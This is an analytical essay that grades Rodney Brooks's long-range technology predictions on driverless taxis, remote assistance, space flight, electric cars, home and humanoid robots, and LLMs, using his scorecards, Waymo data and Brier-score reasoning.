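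By 2025 many of the original dates had passed. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks (2025) added forecasts on quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, brain-like computing and LLMs, all running to 1 January 2036. These will be harder to grade than the old ones. For example, he predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, but he didn't say how good a robot hand would have to be to prove him wrong.

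In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened much sooner than he predicted, but not in the way people had promised. The main example is a driverless taxi that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like within a limited area, which he had dated NET 2032. He wrote that Waymo now had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He didn't count it as a plain miss because the cars rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere responds to queries from the car's software or suggests a path without steering the car. He added that the cars were more restricted than human drivers in where they would stop.

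Brooks has a good case for such a category when he defined the thing in advance. In 2018 he wrote that a flying car had to be able to go anywhere a car can, and that someone in office clothes with no pilot's license had to be able to travel 100 miles in it, much of the way in the air. So he can fairly reject today's electric helicopters, which have no wheels. His 2018 post didn't mention remote help for driverless taxis. But a year later, before any service had removed its drivers, he wrote that a driverless taxi must have no human driver "even operating it remotely". That was fair warning, although answering a car's questions isn't the same as operating it.

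Brooks has also been moving the category closer to green. In 2025 it sounded like an admission that the result was unclear, but in July 2026 he wrote of such cases that he did "want to claim accuracy". In the same post he relaxed his standard for a different forecast, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, by agreeing to count services with remote assistance. This was generous to his critics but did not hurt his score, because he expected Waymo to be in only about ten cities by the end of 2026. If he applied the same standard to the forecast for 2032, it would probably turn red.

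In the July post he also retired the long tables. He will now revisit each old forecast when its date arrives, and otherwise write a yearly summary of the three fields. The final tables have no comments column, so readers have to check the earlier scorecards to learn why a date has its color. He left 19 of the 53 dates open, five of them NIML.

Brooks also makes predictions that he never scores with a color. In *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, a Los Angeles Times column about the sixth scorecard, Hiltzik (2024) quoted his warning that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". Investment in AI has grown enormously since then, though Brooks did say "may". The warning wasn't in his tables, so it doesn't count against him in the scorecard.

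### Calling forecasts early

Brooks sometimes makes an early call, marking a forecast as settled before its date arrives. He made the first in January 2019, a year early, when SpaceX changed its plans for flying two customers around the Moon. In January 2024 he settled his Hyperloop forecast 26 years early, because no operating company was still working on the idea. In January 2025 he settled his forecast about cargo on Mars.

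Some of these calls are safer than others. Spacecraft can make an efficient trip to Mars only when the planets are in the right positions, and cargo would have had to leave in late 2024 to land in 2025. Nobody had launched any, so Brooks risked nothing by scoring that prediction early. The Hyperloop call is very plausible but still a prediction, because somebody could found a new company in the next 26 years.

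In July 2026 he made seven early calls at once. Four of the forecasts were due to be settled at the end of 2026:

- No major city would ban human drivers from a sizable area before 2027.
- Electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027.
- Regular orbital flights for paying customers would not start before 2027.
- Flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026.

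The other three forecasts, which had until the end of 2027, were about taxis in 50 cities, a robot that helps old people with several physical tasks, and a robot that carries a package from a van into a house. Brooks marked six of the seven in his own favor and the one about weekly flights against himself. His reasons were mostly good. For instance, Waymo would have had to go from about ten cities to 50 in a single year.

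Still, he gains little by settling forecasts early, and he decides which ones to settle. He settled the Hyperloop forecast because nobody was working on it. By the same reasoning, he could have settled the second half of his forecast about banning human drivers, in which he expected some major city to ban them by 2031. He left it open, although he wrote that it was "in grave danger" and that no city had even considered a ban, except perhaps Singapore.

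### The space forecasts

Brooks has done well on space, and his two clear misses were both too optimistic. Virgin Galactic flew people to the edge of space on 13 December 2018, less than three weeks before his BY 2018 deadline. SpaceX put people into orbit in 2020, inside his window of 2019 to 2021. He expected a second American company to do the same by 2022, but Boeing took until June 2024, and its capsule then came home empty because of thruster trouble. His other miss was weekly flights to the edge of space. Virgin Galactic stopped flying in June 2024 to build new vehicles, and Blue Origin announced a two-year pause in January 2026 to focus on the Moon. The customer for the trip around the Moon canceled in 2024, and no cargo reached Mars before 2026, although SpaceX had aimed for 2022. His most debatable success concerns regular orbital flights for paying customers. Axiom flew passengers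 to the International Space Station once a year from 2022 to 2025, which some people would call regular, but Brooks replied that most of them were astronauts from national space agencies. Three space forecasts are still open: people using supplies on Mars (NET 2032), a permanent colony there (NET 2036) and rocket travel between cities on Earth (NIML).

### Why a NET forecast is lopsided

A NET forecast can fail only if the event happens too soon, so it is still marked green if the event comes fifty years late or never. The same goes for NIML. Of the 53 dates in the original post, 36 are NET and six are NIML, so Brooks would get 42 right if none of the events ever happened. Only ten are BY, and one is a year with no label. Of the 19 dates still open, only two are BY.

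Brooks can therefore be badly wrong about a technology and still mark his forecast green. In July 2026 he called his forecasts for people on Mars "wildly optimistic" but still expected to mark them correct. He had noticed the problem by January 2022, when he reviewed two forecasts, one about special freeway lanes for driverless cars and one about garages where cars park themselves. He had thought both ideas were practical, but no company had taken them up. He asked whether he had earned any credit for such forecasts, and he changed the color of the one about lanes to show he had been too optimistic.

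Forecasters usually avoid this problem by giving probabilities and scoring them. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and what happened, where 1 means the event occurred and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose that by NET 2026 Brooks meant a 10 percent chance of the event happening before 2026. If it doesn't happen, he scores

(0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

and if it does, he scores

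(0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

So one miss costs as much as 81 hits. That sounds harsh, but someone who says 10 percent should expect to miss about one time in ten, for an average of

(9 × 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.09

Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. On this reading, one red among ten NET forecasts wouldn't count against Brooks. Ten greens wouldn't be remarkable either, since that would happen about 35 percent of the time if the forecasts were independent.

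Brooks didn't give probabilities, so nobody can calculate his actual Brier score. If he meant that an event had a 1 percent chance of happening, a miss would score 0.98 instead of the 0.81 it would score at 10 percent, and he should almost never miss.

The Brier score also doesn't account for how easy a question is. Anyone can score well by predicting that people won't live on Neptune by 2030, so to tell whether a green is impressive, we have to know what other people expected. Someone who trusted SpaceX's schedule and gave an 80 percent chance of cargo on Mars before 2026 would have scored 0.64, far worse than the 0.01 in the example, while a 1 percent forecast would have scored 0.0001 and beaten Brooks. His NET forecasts deserve the most credit where well-informed people confidently predicted earlier dates, as many car companies did in 2017.

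## How have the forecasts on self-driving cars fared?

In March 2017 Brooks copied a list of predictions by car companies and their suppliers from a website about driverless cars, and he has shown it in his scorecards since at least January 2020. Audi expected full autonomy by 2017, Ford by 2021 and Jaguar Land Rover by 2024. In January 2026 Brooks counted 20 predictions on the list, 18 of which had fallen due by the end of 2025, and found that none of them had come true, even late. Hiltzik mentioned another forecast from the time, Elon Musk's 2015 promise of a fully autonomous Tesla by 2018.

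Brooks's total number of self-driving car forecasts has changed. It was 21 in January 2021 and 23 in January 2022, when he wrote that 17 had come due. One more came due in 2024 and three in 2025, which should make 21 out of 23, not the 18 out of 20 he reports. He may have miscounted or dropped three lines from the chart. He counts none as met under either total.

Brooks defines a driverless car more strictly than most people do, but that makes little difference to this list, because a company that has given up has missed its date under any definition. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, in 2022 after spending $3.6 billion, and in December 2020 Uber gave away its driverless-car division along with $400 million in cash. The list probably makes the whole field look more foolish than it was, because a website like that collects bold announcements, which companies have good commercial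 reasons to make. As early as the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors (GM) was promising autonomous vehicles by 1960. Still, Brooks was right about the early 2020s and these companies were wrong, even though they knew their own engineering better than any outsider did.

### From a Phoenix suburb to 14 cities

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had cars with nobody in them on public roads near Phoenix by the end of 2017. During 2019 it began using driverless cars as taxis in the suburb of Chandler, at first for a few hundred pre-approved people. The taxis didn't run in the rain. Waymo opened the service to the public in October 2020.

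Brooks refused to count Waymo's service in Chandler. In January 2020 he had objected that Chandler, the 84th largest city in the country, was hardly a major one. A year later he focused on the remote staff who watched over the cars. Waymo wouldn't say whether each of them watched more than one car, and it was reasonable at the time to suspect that they didn't, which would mean Waymo had only moved the driver to an office.

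GM's subsidiary Cruise was the first to run a regular self-driving service in the middle of a major city. In May 2022 Brooks described three rides he had taken in San Francisco in one evening. Cruise had about 32 cars there, running in good weather from roughly 10:30 p.m. to 5 a.m. The cars avoided traffic and tended to make three right turns instead of a left turn across oncoming cars, so a trip took about twice as long as with a human driver. Brooks still called the service "truly driverless" and congratulated Cruise on it.

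In 2023 Cruise and Waymo both began selling rides in San Francisco around the clock. That October a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over the pedestrian and then dragged them 20 feet while trying to pull off the road. California suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations the same month, as Brooks (2024) recounted, and by the end of the year its 950 cars were off American roads. GM shut the taxi business down in December 2024, after nearly a decade and $10 billion in spending.

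Waymo kept growing. It gave 4 million rides in 2024, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and added Austin and Atlanta in 2025. On 1 September 2026 it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Waymo usually starts with people on a waiting list. It opened to them in Dallas in February and to everyone else in August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In October it opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

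The company doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cited Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The ten largest city fleets total at least 3,600 cars. Brooks quoted a similar estimate from August 2025 of 1,836 cars in five cities, so the fleet roughly doubled in a year.

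The best figures on rides come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day. That was 50 percent more than in September 2025, but growth within the year was much slower, and the third quarter had 3 percent fewer rides than the second.

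Part of the reason was that Waymo stopped using freeways on 19 May 2026 because of safety incidents. It had started carrying some customers on stretches of freeway around San Francisco by late 2025. It returned to freeways at the end of July and restored access gradually. In early August, it had not yet begun driverless freeway tests in Dallas.

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10 in the quarter before. This was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published figures in this form. California counts even minor contact, which human drivers often don't report, so the rate isn't comparable with ordinary crash statistics for human drivers. In January 2025 Brooks questioned the claim that driverless cars were safer, partly because the whole industry had logged only about 70 million miles. That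 objection is getting weaker, since Waymo now drives nearly half that distance in California in a single quarter.

Waymo has no close rival in the United States. Amazon's Zoox has vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the end of 2025 its rides were free, but people had to apply for them. In July 2026 Brooks wrote that the San Francisco service had grown but was still not really open to the public.

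Tesla has delivered less despite promising much more. In April 2019 Musk said there would be a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one that existed at the end of that year, but there were none. Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In July 2026 Brooks still excluded the service from his count because, he said, every car had a human driver on board or following in another car.

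### Is a car that asks for help driverless?

Whether Brooks got his most important car forecast right depends on whether a car that receives remote assistance is driverless. He says it isn't.

Brooks became much firmer about this after Cruise collapsed. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance only 2 to 4 percent of the time. He said the newspaper's intervention figure counted every request, including many the car had resolved before anyone looked, and that the staffing figure probably included people who cleaned and charged the cars. Brooks had taken almost forty Cruise rides in 2023 and was embarrassed to learn that people had been helping. He had good reason to be annoyed, but the help can't have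 been much like ordinary driving if a robotics professor riding in the car couldn't detect it.

Brooks's objection is partly about definitions. The usual scale of driving automation comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International. A Level 4 car does all the driving within set limits, such as one city in good weather, and a Level 5 car has no such limits. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that relying on remote people "is not what level 4 promises". He based this on a summary chart, which indicates that nobody will have to take over the driving at Level 4 or 5.

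The full SAE standard doesn't support Brooks. Its 2021 revision distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't handle, but the car keeps driving itself. A car that receives such advice can still be Level 4. SAE added these definitions three years after Brooks made his forecasts, so he couldn't have used them in 2018, but he could have in 2026.

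In November 2025, a delivery truck outside Brooks's house was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the truck's side when an empty Waymo coming down the hill tried to squeeze by. Brooks feared that it would injure the delivery driver, so he walked straight at the car until it backed up. It tried twice more, and he blocked it each time. The car then sat still for a while, turned partway around, paused, and drove off up the hill. Brooks inferred that a remote worker had picked a spot on the road for it to go to.

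If he was right, the worker chose the destination and the car did the steering, which is remote assistance under J3016. The incident still reflects very badly on Waymo, because the car made the dangerous decisions by itself and help seems to have come only after a man on foot had stopped it three times.

The definition is harder to apply when a car requests a person's confirmation that it is safe to proceed. Judging whether a junction is clear is part of driving, and a person who checks the camera images and confirms that it is clear has made part of that judgment. These requests are Brooks's strongest example, and they were central to what happened in San Francisco on Saturday, 20 December 2025.

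### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut in San Francisco began in the late morning and had spread across much of the city by nightfall. Drivers there are supposed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as if it had a stop sign at every entrance. Many Waymos just stopped and waited, and soon they were blocking busy junctions.

Waymo explained three days later that its cars can treat dark signals as four-way stops but "may occasionally request a confirmation check" from a person. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in requests. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over. It said the checks dated from its early deployment and that it would now give the cars information about power cuts so they could act more decisively.

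Brooks took the 7,000 dark signals as a measure of how much work the remote staff faced. But Waymo's figure is for successful crossings, and the cars asked for confirmation at only some of them. Even so, it's easy to see how a backlog could develop. Suppose that 1,000 cars each cover 10 miles an hour and that they need help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, which was Waymo's average in California in the third quarter of 2026. In an ordinary hour the staff would get

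1,000 × 10 × 4.9 ÷ 1,000 = 49 requests

If the 7,000 crossings took place over seven hours and the cars asked for confirmation at one in four, they would add 250 requests an hour. A staff big enough to answer twice the usual number would fall behind by about 200 an hour, and the cars still waiting would get in the way of other traffic.

These assumptions are only illustrative, but they show that, unlike human taxi drivers, a thousand cars with the same software can all need advice at the same moment. Brooks wondered what would happen in San Francisco's next big earthquake, which is a better question than whether the word "driverless" applies. The mobile phone network might fail too, and the support workers would have their own families to think about.

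Brooks and Waymo also disagree about the remedy. Brooks regards the confirmation checks as a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it put so many cars on the road, and he thinks the company is now solving the problem by removing a safety feature. Waymo presents the checks as a precaution it no longer needs. Who is right depends mostly on how often a worker's answer differed from what the car was about to do, because if it almost never did, the checks were only causing delays.

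### What remote help costs

Brooks also pointed out that every person employed to support driverless taxis reduces the money car companies hoped to save by not paying drivers. When he made new ten-year predictions in 2025, he called the rate of human intervention the "key metric" for whether self-driving cars would succeed.

According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believed help was needed "every few miles", which is dozens of times as often. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a car might send a quick query without making a stop that the regulator counts.

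On the official count, at least, the work is a small part of the cost of a ride. Even if every stop took five minutes of a worker's time, the average would be

161,824 × 5 × 60 ÷ 4,080,000 ≈ 12 seconds per ride

A human taxi driver has to be there for the whole trip. Waymo also has to pay people to wait for the next emergency, so the true cost is higher, but it would have to be far higher to cancel the saving.

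Other costs look more important. Waymo needs people to clean and charge the cars, and it pays gig workers around $20 through an app called Honk to do things like close a door a passenger left open. In California, 47.9 percent of the miles its cars drove in the third quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Hubbard suggested that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were getting into position for new areas. Waymo did not improve on Brooks's key metric, the rate of remote assistance per mile, which was the same in both quarters.

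### The forecasts one by one

The table gives Brooks's own verdict on 13 of his 18 car forecasts as of July 2026, and how a strict outsider might score them in December.

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's verdict | Strict outside reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public freeway has a lane only for driverless cars | NET 2021 | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |
| In such a lane, cars communicate and drive faster and closer together | NET 2024 | Right | Right, but too optimistic in the same way |
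| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Right | Right, unless a Phoenix suburb counts |
| Such taxis in 10 major cities, using cars that have drivers at other times | NET 2025 | Right | Right |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Right (early call) | Probably right, but not settled |
| Driverless vehicles deliver packages in a small part of a major city | NET 2023 | Right | Right |
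| A profitable garage where cars park themselves | NET 2023 | Right | Right, but closer than he thought |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in a limited area | NET 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | Wrong by about eight years |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | Open | Open |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | First date right (early call), second open | The same |
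| Most US cities have such rules in most of their downtown | NET 2045 | Open | Open |
| Electric cars reach 30 percent of US sales | NET 2027 | Right (early call) | Right |
| Electric cars reach essentially 100 percent of US sales | NET 2038 | Open | Open |

Three of the other five forecasts are about flying cars. The first is NET 2036, and all three are open because no company sells anything that meets Brooks's definition. The last two forecasts are NIML. One is about the first accident in which a car has to apply a solution to the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Brooks's own solution is to "stomp on the damn brakes". The other is about a system that carries private cars under a city on pallets at more than 100 miles an hour.

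Most of the verdicts are easy to accept, but the one on the first restricted taxi service is less certain. If Waymo's 2020 service doesn't count, the first candidate is Cruise's service in San Francisco in 2022, the year Brooks gave as the earliest.

The forecast about picking people up anywhere is his one serious miss, and he has three possible defenses.

Brooks can argue that remote assistance disqualifies Waymo's service, but his 2018 post used "driverless" less strictly. In it, he described Waymo's empty cars in Phoenix as "actual unoccupied cars" and repeated a joke that they were the first "driverless driverless cars". He also called Cruise's taxis "truly driverless" until he learned about the remote staff. At the time, he seems to have cared mainly about whether there was a driver in the car.

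Brooks can also say that Waymo doesn't really let passengers choose where to get out. He has complained for two years that the cars sometimes drop him half a block from his house, even in the rain, and that he can't change the spot. He wrote in 2018 that the service should do what Uber and ordinary taxis do, so the objection is fair, but it is rather minor for a gap of eight years.

Brooks's best defense, which he seldom uses, is that he wrote in the 2018 post that his milestones "are not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses". Waymo was taking in about $350 million a year at the end of 2025, by his account, and it had raised $5.6 billion to expand, but a company can collect a lot of fares and still lose money. Brooks could reasonably say that he had been right if Waymo turned out to be unsustainable and closed before 2032, though this defense will fail too if Waymo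 makes a steady profit before then.

Brooks has since stopped treating the forecast as undecided. In July 2026 he wrote that nine car forecasts remained, six dated from 2031 to 2045 and three marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"). The open car forecasts in his table total nine only if this one is excluded.

### Why the lanes and garages never came

Several of Brooks's 2018 forecasts assumed, wrongly, that driverless cars wouldn't simply replace ordinary cars one for one. He compared them to the first automobiles, which needed paved roads and eventually produced suburbs. He expected cities to add special lanes, marked pick-up points and areas closed to human drivers. He also expected driverless taxis with fixed stops to spread to 50 cities before taxis that could stop anywhere worked in even one.

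Waymo did almost the opposite, building cars that could cope with ordinary streets and skipping the marked stops. As a result, the flexible taxi arrived early and there was little reason to build anything special for it. Brooks had thought special lanes were the safe way onto the freeway, and he recalled an American consortium that was working on automated highways in 1997. He blames the promise of fully self-driving cars for ending such projects, and argues that smart roads would have cost much less per car than Waymo's sensors. He may be right about the cost, but his argument passes over the kind of obstacle he usually warns others about, since somebody would first have had to persuade cities and states to build the roads.

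The ban on human drivers, which no city has tried, depends on the same idea. Brooks reasoned that without people at the wheel, the cars in an area could coordinate with one another and nobody would do anything stupid.

Brooks's forecast about garages was closer to failing than he realized. In January 2023 he wrote that no one seemed to be working on cars that park themselves, but Mercedes and the supplier Bosch had introduced such a system at Stuttgart Airport the year before. Automotive News Europe's *Why driverless parking faces long road to wide availability* (2023) explained that a driver gets out at the garage and taps a phone, and the car goes to a space booked in advance. Mercedes planned to offer this in "hundreds" of garages over the next few years. The forecast still holds because Brooks specified a profitable garage with no people in it, and one newly opened airport system isn't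 enough to show that such a garage exists.

Brooks's forecast about package delivery held up better. By the end of 2020 the company Nuro said it had tested tiny driverless delivery vehicles in California without a car following them, though testing is not the same as running a business. In 2022 Amazon dropped its own project to deliver packages to homes with driverless vehicles.

### Will Waymo reach 50 cities before 2028?

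Brooks settled this forecast early, in July 2026. He assumed Waymo would double from five cities to ten that year, but he didn't believe a company that had just pulled its cars off the freeways could grow fivefold in 2027.

Part of that argument was out of date within two months. With 14 cities, Waymo needs to grow about 3.6-fold to reach 50. If it ends the year with 14, it will have added nine cities in 2026, and another nine would bring it to 23. If it instead grew by the same proportion again, it would reach

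14 × (14 ÷ 5) ≈ 39

So Brooks will probably be right, though with much less room to spare than he thought.

The count also depends on how the prediction is read. He asked for 50 "of the 100 biggest US cities", and a single Waymo service can cover more than one of them. Its Phoenix service began in Chandler, which Brooks himself ranked 84th, and its San Francisco service reaches San Jose. Counting Chandler and San Jose separately gives 16 cities, and a careful count of other suburbs would give more. But Brooks also originally specified cars that work with human drivers at other times. He had in mind something like a private Tesla that earns money as a taxi while its owner is at work. Waymo doesn't offer that anywhere, so on a literal reading the count is still zero.

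Not all of Waymo's growth brings it closer to 50 cities. The October expansion described in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) was entirely in places where it already operated. Weather could also slow it down. In January, Brooks pointed out that Waymo had made no promises about cities that regularly get a lot of snow. Denver is one, and this is Waymo's first winter there with paying customers.

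### Electric cars

In 2018 people on social media told Brooks he was far too pessimistic in forecasting that battery-powered cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027. One reader of the original post bet that they would reach 50 percent by 2030.

For a while it looked as if the critics might be right. The electric share rose from 1.7 percent in 2020 to 5.8 percent in 2022. In January 2023 Brooks noted that electric sales had grown by 68 percent in a year and worked out what would happen if that continued. Starting from 6 percent in 2022, the share in 2025 would be

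6 × 1.68³ ≈ 28 percent

Brooks warned that this was a big "if", but he briefly began to think that 30 percent was possible in 2026, even though he had listed exponentials among the deadly sins of prediction. The actual share in 2025 was less than 8.5 percent.

The highest quarterly share in his figures so far was 10.5 percent, in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers hurried to claim a federal tax credit before it ended on 30 September. In July 2026 Brooks thought high gas prices might raise the share by a percentage point or two, but that manufacturers had cut production too far for it to rise much more. The share would have had to more than triple in a year to prove him wrong.

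This forecast is one of Brooks's clearest successes, though the quality of the cars has little to do with it. In Norway, where taxes on gasoline cars are high, 89 percent of new cars sold in 2024 were fully electric.

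## How have the forecasts on robots and general AI fared?

Brooks's 2018 table on robotics and AI has 14 forecasts with 20 dates. By July 2026 he had settled 13 of the dates, conceding that he was wrong on two of them, and left the other seven open. More than half of the forecasts have no agreed test, so his record may not be as excellent as it looks.

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's verdict | Is there a clear test? |
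|---|---|---|---|
| Academics start to grumble about the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | Right | Yes, but it was already true |
| The technical press reports on those limits | BY 2018 | Right | Yes |
| The popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Right | Fairly clear |
| Investors realize that a start-up needs more than deep learning | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic | No |
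| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right | No |
| The press and researchers move past the Turing test (can a machine pass for a person in conversation?) and Asimov's fictional laws of robotics | NET 2022 | Right | No |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open | No |
| A robot gets around almost any US home | Lab demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | First date right, others open | Fairly clear |
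| A robot gives old people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Right (early call) | Yes |
| A robot carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration NET 2025, in service NET 2028 | Right (second date an early call) | Yes |
| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns | Lab demonstration NET 2023, in service 2025 | Second date too optimistic | No |
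| An AI has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open | No |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open | No |
| A robot has a real idea of its own existence, or understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open | No |

### Homes, doorsteps and elder care

In January 2026 Brooks reported that nobody had shown a robot that could get around a cluttered home with steps, even in a laboratory. Amazon's home robot Astro and a robot vacuum from the company Matic navigate a house impressively well, but neither can handle even one step. In July Brooks added that the "homes" in humanoid videos are movie sets with wide walkways and nobody in the way.

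This verdict is more debatable than he suggests, because some four-legged robots can climb stairs. Brooks doesn't count the small ones as home robots because he says they can't do anything useful and flail their legs, which makes them unsafe around children. But in 2018 he asked only for a robot that could get around, and didn't mention safety or usefulness. He gives a better reason in the same scorecard, which is that four-legged robots are wider than people, often slip and can't open unfamiliar doors. A robot like that would struggle with the narrow pathways and clutter he did mention in 2018.

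The delivery forecast is easier to judge because Brooks required the robot to put the package inside the front door. A reader of his original post pointed out that the company Starship's small wheeled robots were already bringing people packages and pizzas. Brooks agreed that such robots would be very useful, but not to somebody too frail to carry a package up the steps. In July 2026 he wrote that food-delivery robots still involve at least three people per trip: one to load the food, a customer to take it out and a remote operator who can step in.

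A 2019 film by a US carmaker and a humanoid robot company comes closer. It shows a humanoid getting out of a van, passing an electric scooter on a wide sidewalk, climbing three steps and leaving a package on the stoop. If this counted as a laboratory demonstration, Brooks's forecast of "no earlier than 2025" would be wrong by about six years. He calls the film one of the first examples of humanoid "theater", meant to show what such a delivery might look like. The package also stayed outside, so he can reject the film under his original wording.

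The evidence clearly supports Brooks on elder care. His criterion was a single robot that could help with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. In January 2026 he wrote that a few laboratories had demonstrated robots for single tasks, and in July he wrote that none of these worked "again and again". He thinks no current robot senses and controls forces nearly well enough for this work.

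Brooks isn't happy that his forecast was right. In 2018 he expected governments to see that aging countries would run short of carers and to fund the basic research, but they didn't. He now suggests building a specialized machine that does the lifting alongside a human carer, so that one carer could look after more people.

The robot tests of late 2026 don't overturn any of these verdicts. Tying a knot or spreading out a T-shirt is progress in handling objects, but it isn't evidence that a robot can climb to a stranger's porch or lift someone out of a bath. To prove Brooks wrong about elder care or deliveries, a company would need to have such a robot in service by the end of 2027.

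That is unlikely, mainly because of reliability. In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks gave what he calls his third law of robotics. After a laboratory demonstration, a robot needs at least ten years of steady improvement before it works 99.9 percent of the time, and ten more years for each additional nine. He thinks real work requires 99.99 percent or better. Suppose a household robot does 50 jobs a day. At 99.9 percent it fails once every

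1 ÷ (50 × 0.001) = 20 days

and at 99.99 percent, once every 200 days. A failure might mean a dropped cup, or a dropped person.

Brooks's forecasts allowed much less time between demonstration and product than his own law does. He allowed three years between a laboratory delivery robot and one in service, and four years between demonstrating a home robot and selling an expensive one. Around the same time, he told Ford that it takes about 30 years to turn a laboratory demonstration into a practical product. His dates were only minimums, so he didn't strictly contradict himself, but he could have applied his law and chosen later ones. In July 2026 he described the two remaining dates for home robots as "in real danger", meaning that the products will probably arrive later, which can't make a "no earlier than" (NET) forecast wrong.

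The third law comes from experience with robots that engineers mostly programmed by hand, and it may not hold for robots controlled by large AI models. Progress as fast as Playground measured in late 2026 could shorten the first ten years considerably. But Playground counted tasks that a system completes at least 80 percent of the time, and a robot that succeeds 80 percent of the time fails 200 times as often as one that succeeds 99.9 percent.

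The forecast about hands will be the hardest of the physical ones to settle. When a reader asked in 2018 how anyone would define a dexterous hand, Brooks called the reader pedantic and replied, "I'll know a dexterous robot when I shake hands with it!" The lack of a definition matters because he also gave a deadline of 2040, the only remaining date in this table that could prove too optimistic.

### Humanoids as products

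Brooks didn't mention humanoids in his 2018 forecasts, but he has since made them one of the main targets of his criticism. In January 2025 he wrote that it would be decades before they took people's jobs. He described a party in March 2023 where a humanoid bartender told jokes and shakily mixed drinks. A waiter was staring at it in alarm, and she was relieved when he told her that a person was operating it remotely.

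A year later Brooks listed the problems a buyer would have to overlook to believe the companies' promises. The robots grasp things painfully slowly, usually with a simple pinch. Their batteries last only minutes, and they can't recharge themselves. A person controls them when companies show them handling objects in front of an audience, and the companies also plan to use remote operators for robots in customers' homes.

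One chief executive predicted that humanoids would be in 10 percent of US households by 2030. Brooks responded that such forecasts assumed adoption "multiple orders of magnitude faster" than that of any technology in history. That can't be right, because even two orders of magnitude means a hundred times as fast. If humanoids took five years to reach 10 percent of households, every earlier technology would have needed at least 500 years, and mobile phones took far less. The forecast is implausible because the robots can't yet do the housework, not because they would have to spread faster than any earlier product.

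Some people in the industry agree with much of this. Brooks quoted a Wall Street Journal story from December 2025 in which several company leaders tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, called today's humanoids the right idea but compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. That comparison leaves room for optimism, since Apple released the iPhone 14 years after the Newton. According to the Journal, start-ups said their robots "mostly" weren't useful yet, which is milder than Brooks's claim that they do no practical work at all.

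Brooks also doubts that humanoids will become very cheap, because a motor half the size can't lift the same load. Robot arms therefore can't follow anything like Moore's law, but mass production could still make humanoids much cheaper, as it did early cars without shrinking their engines.

Brooks does expect useful robots that are called "humanoid", but he predicts that their makers will replace the feet with wheels, change the number of arms, and swap many of the hands for simple grippers or suction cups. Because he announced this in advance, he can fairly deny that a wheeled machine proves the humanoid companies right.

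### Are LLMs "beyond deep learning"?

Brooks is proudest of his forecast that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He wrote in 2018 that somebody would already be working on it and that papers about it would already exist. He now says LLMs made the forecast come true. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced their basic design, had come out in June 2017.

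Brooks admits that he had no idea the next big thing in AI would be LLMs and that he was lucky with the date. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before his prediction window opened. He argues that it was on people's minds that December but became the big thing only during 2023. That is reasonable, although in January 2023 he was still guessing that the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

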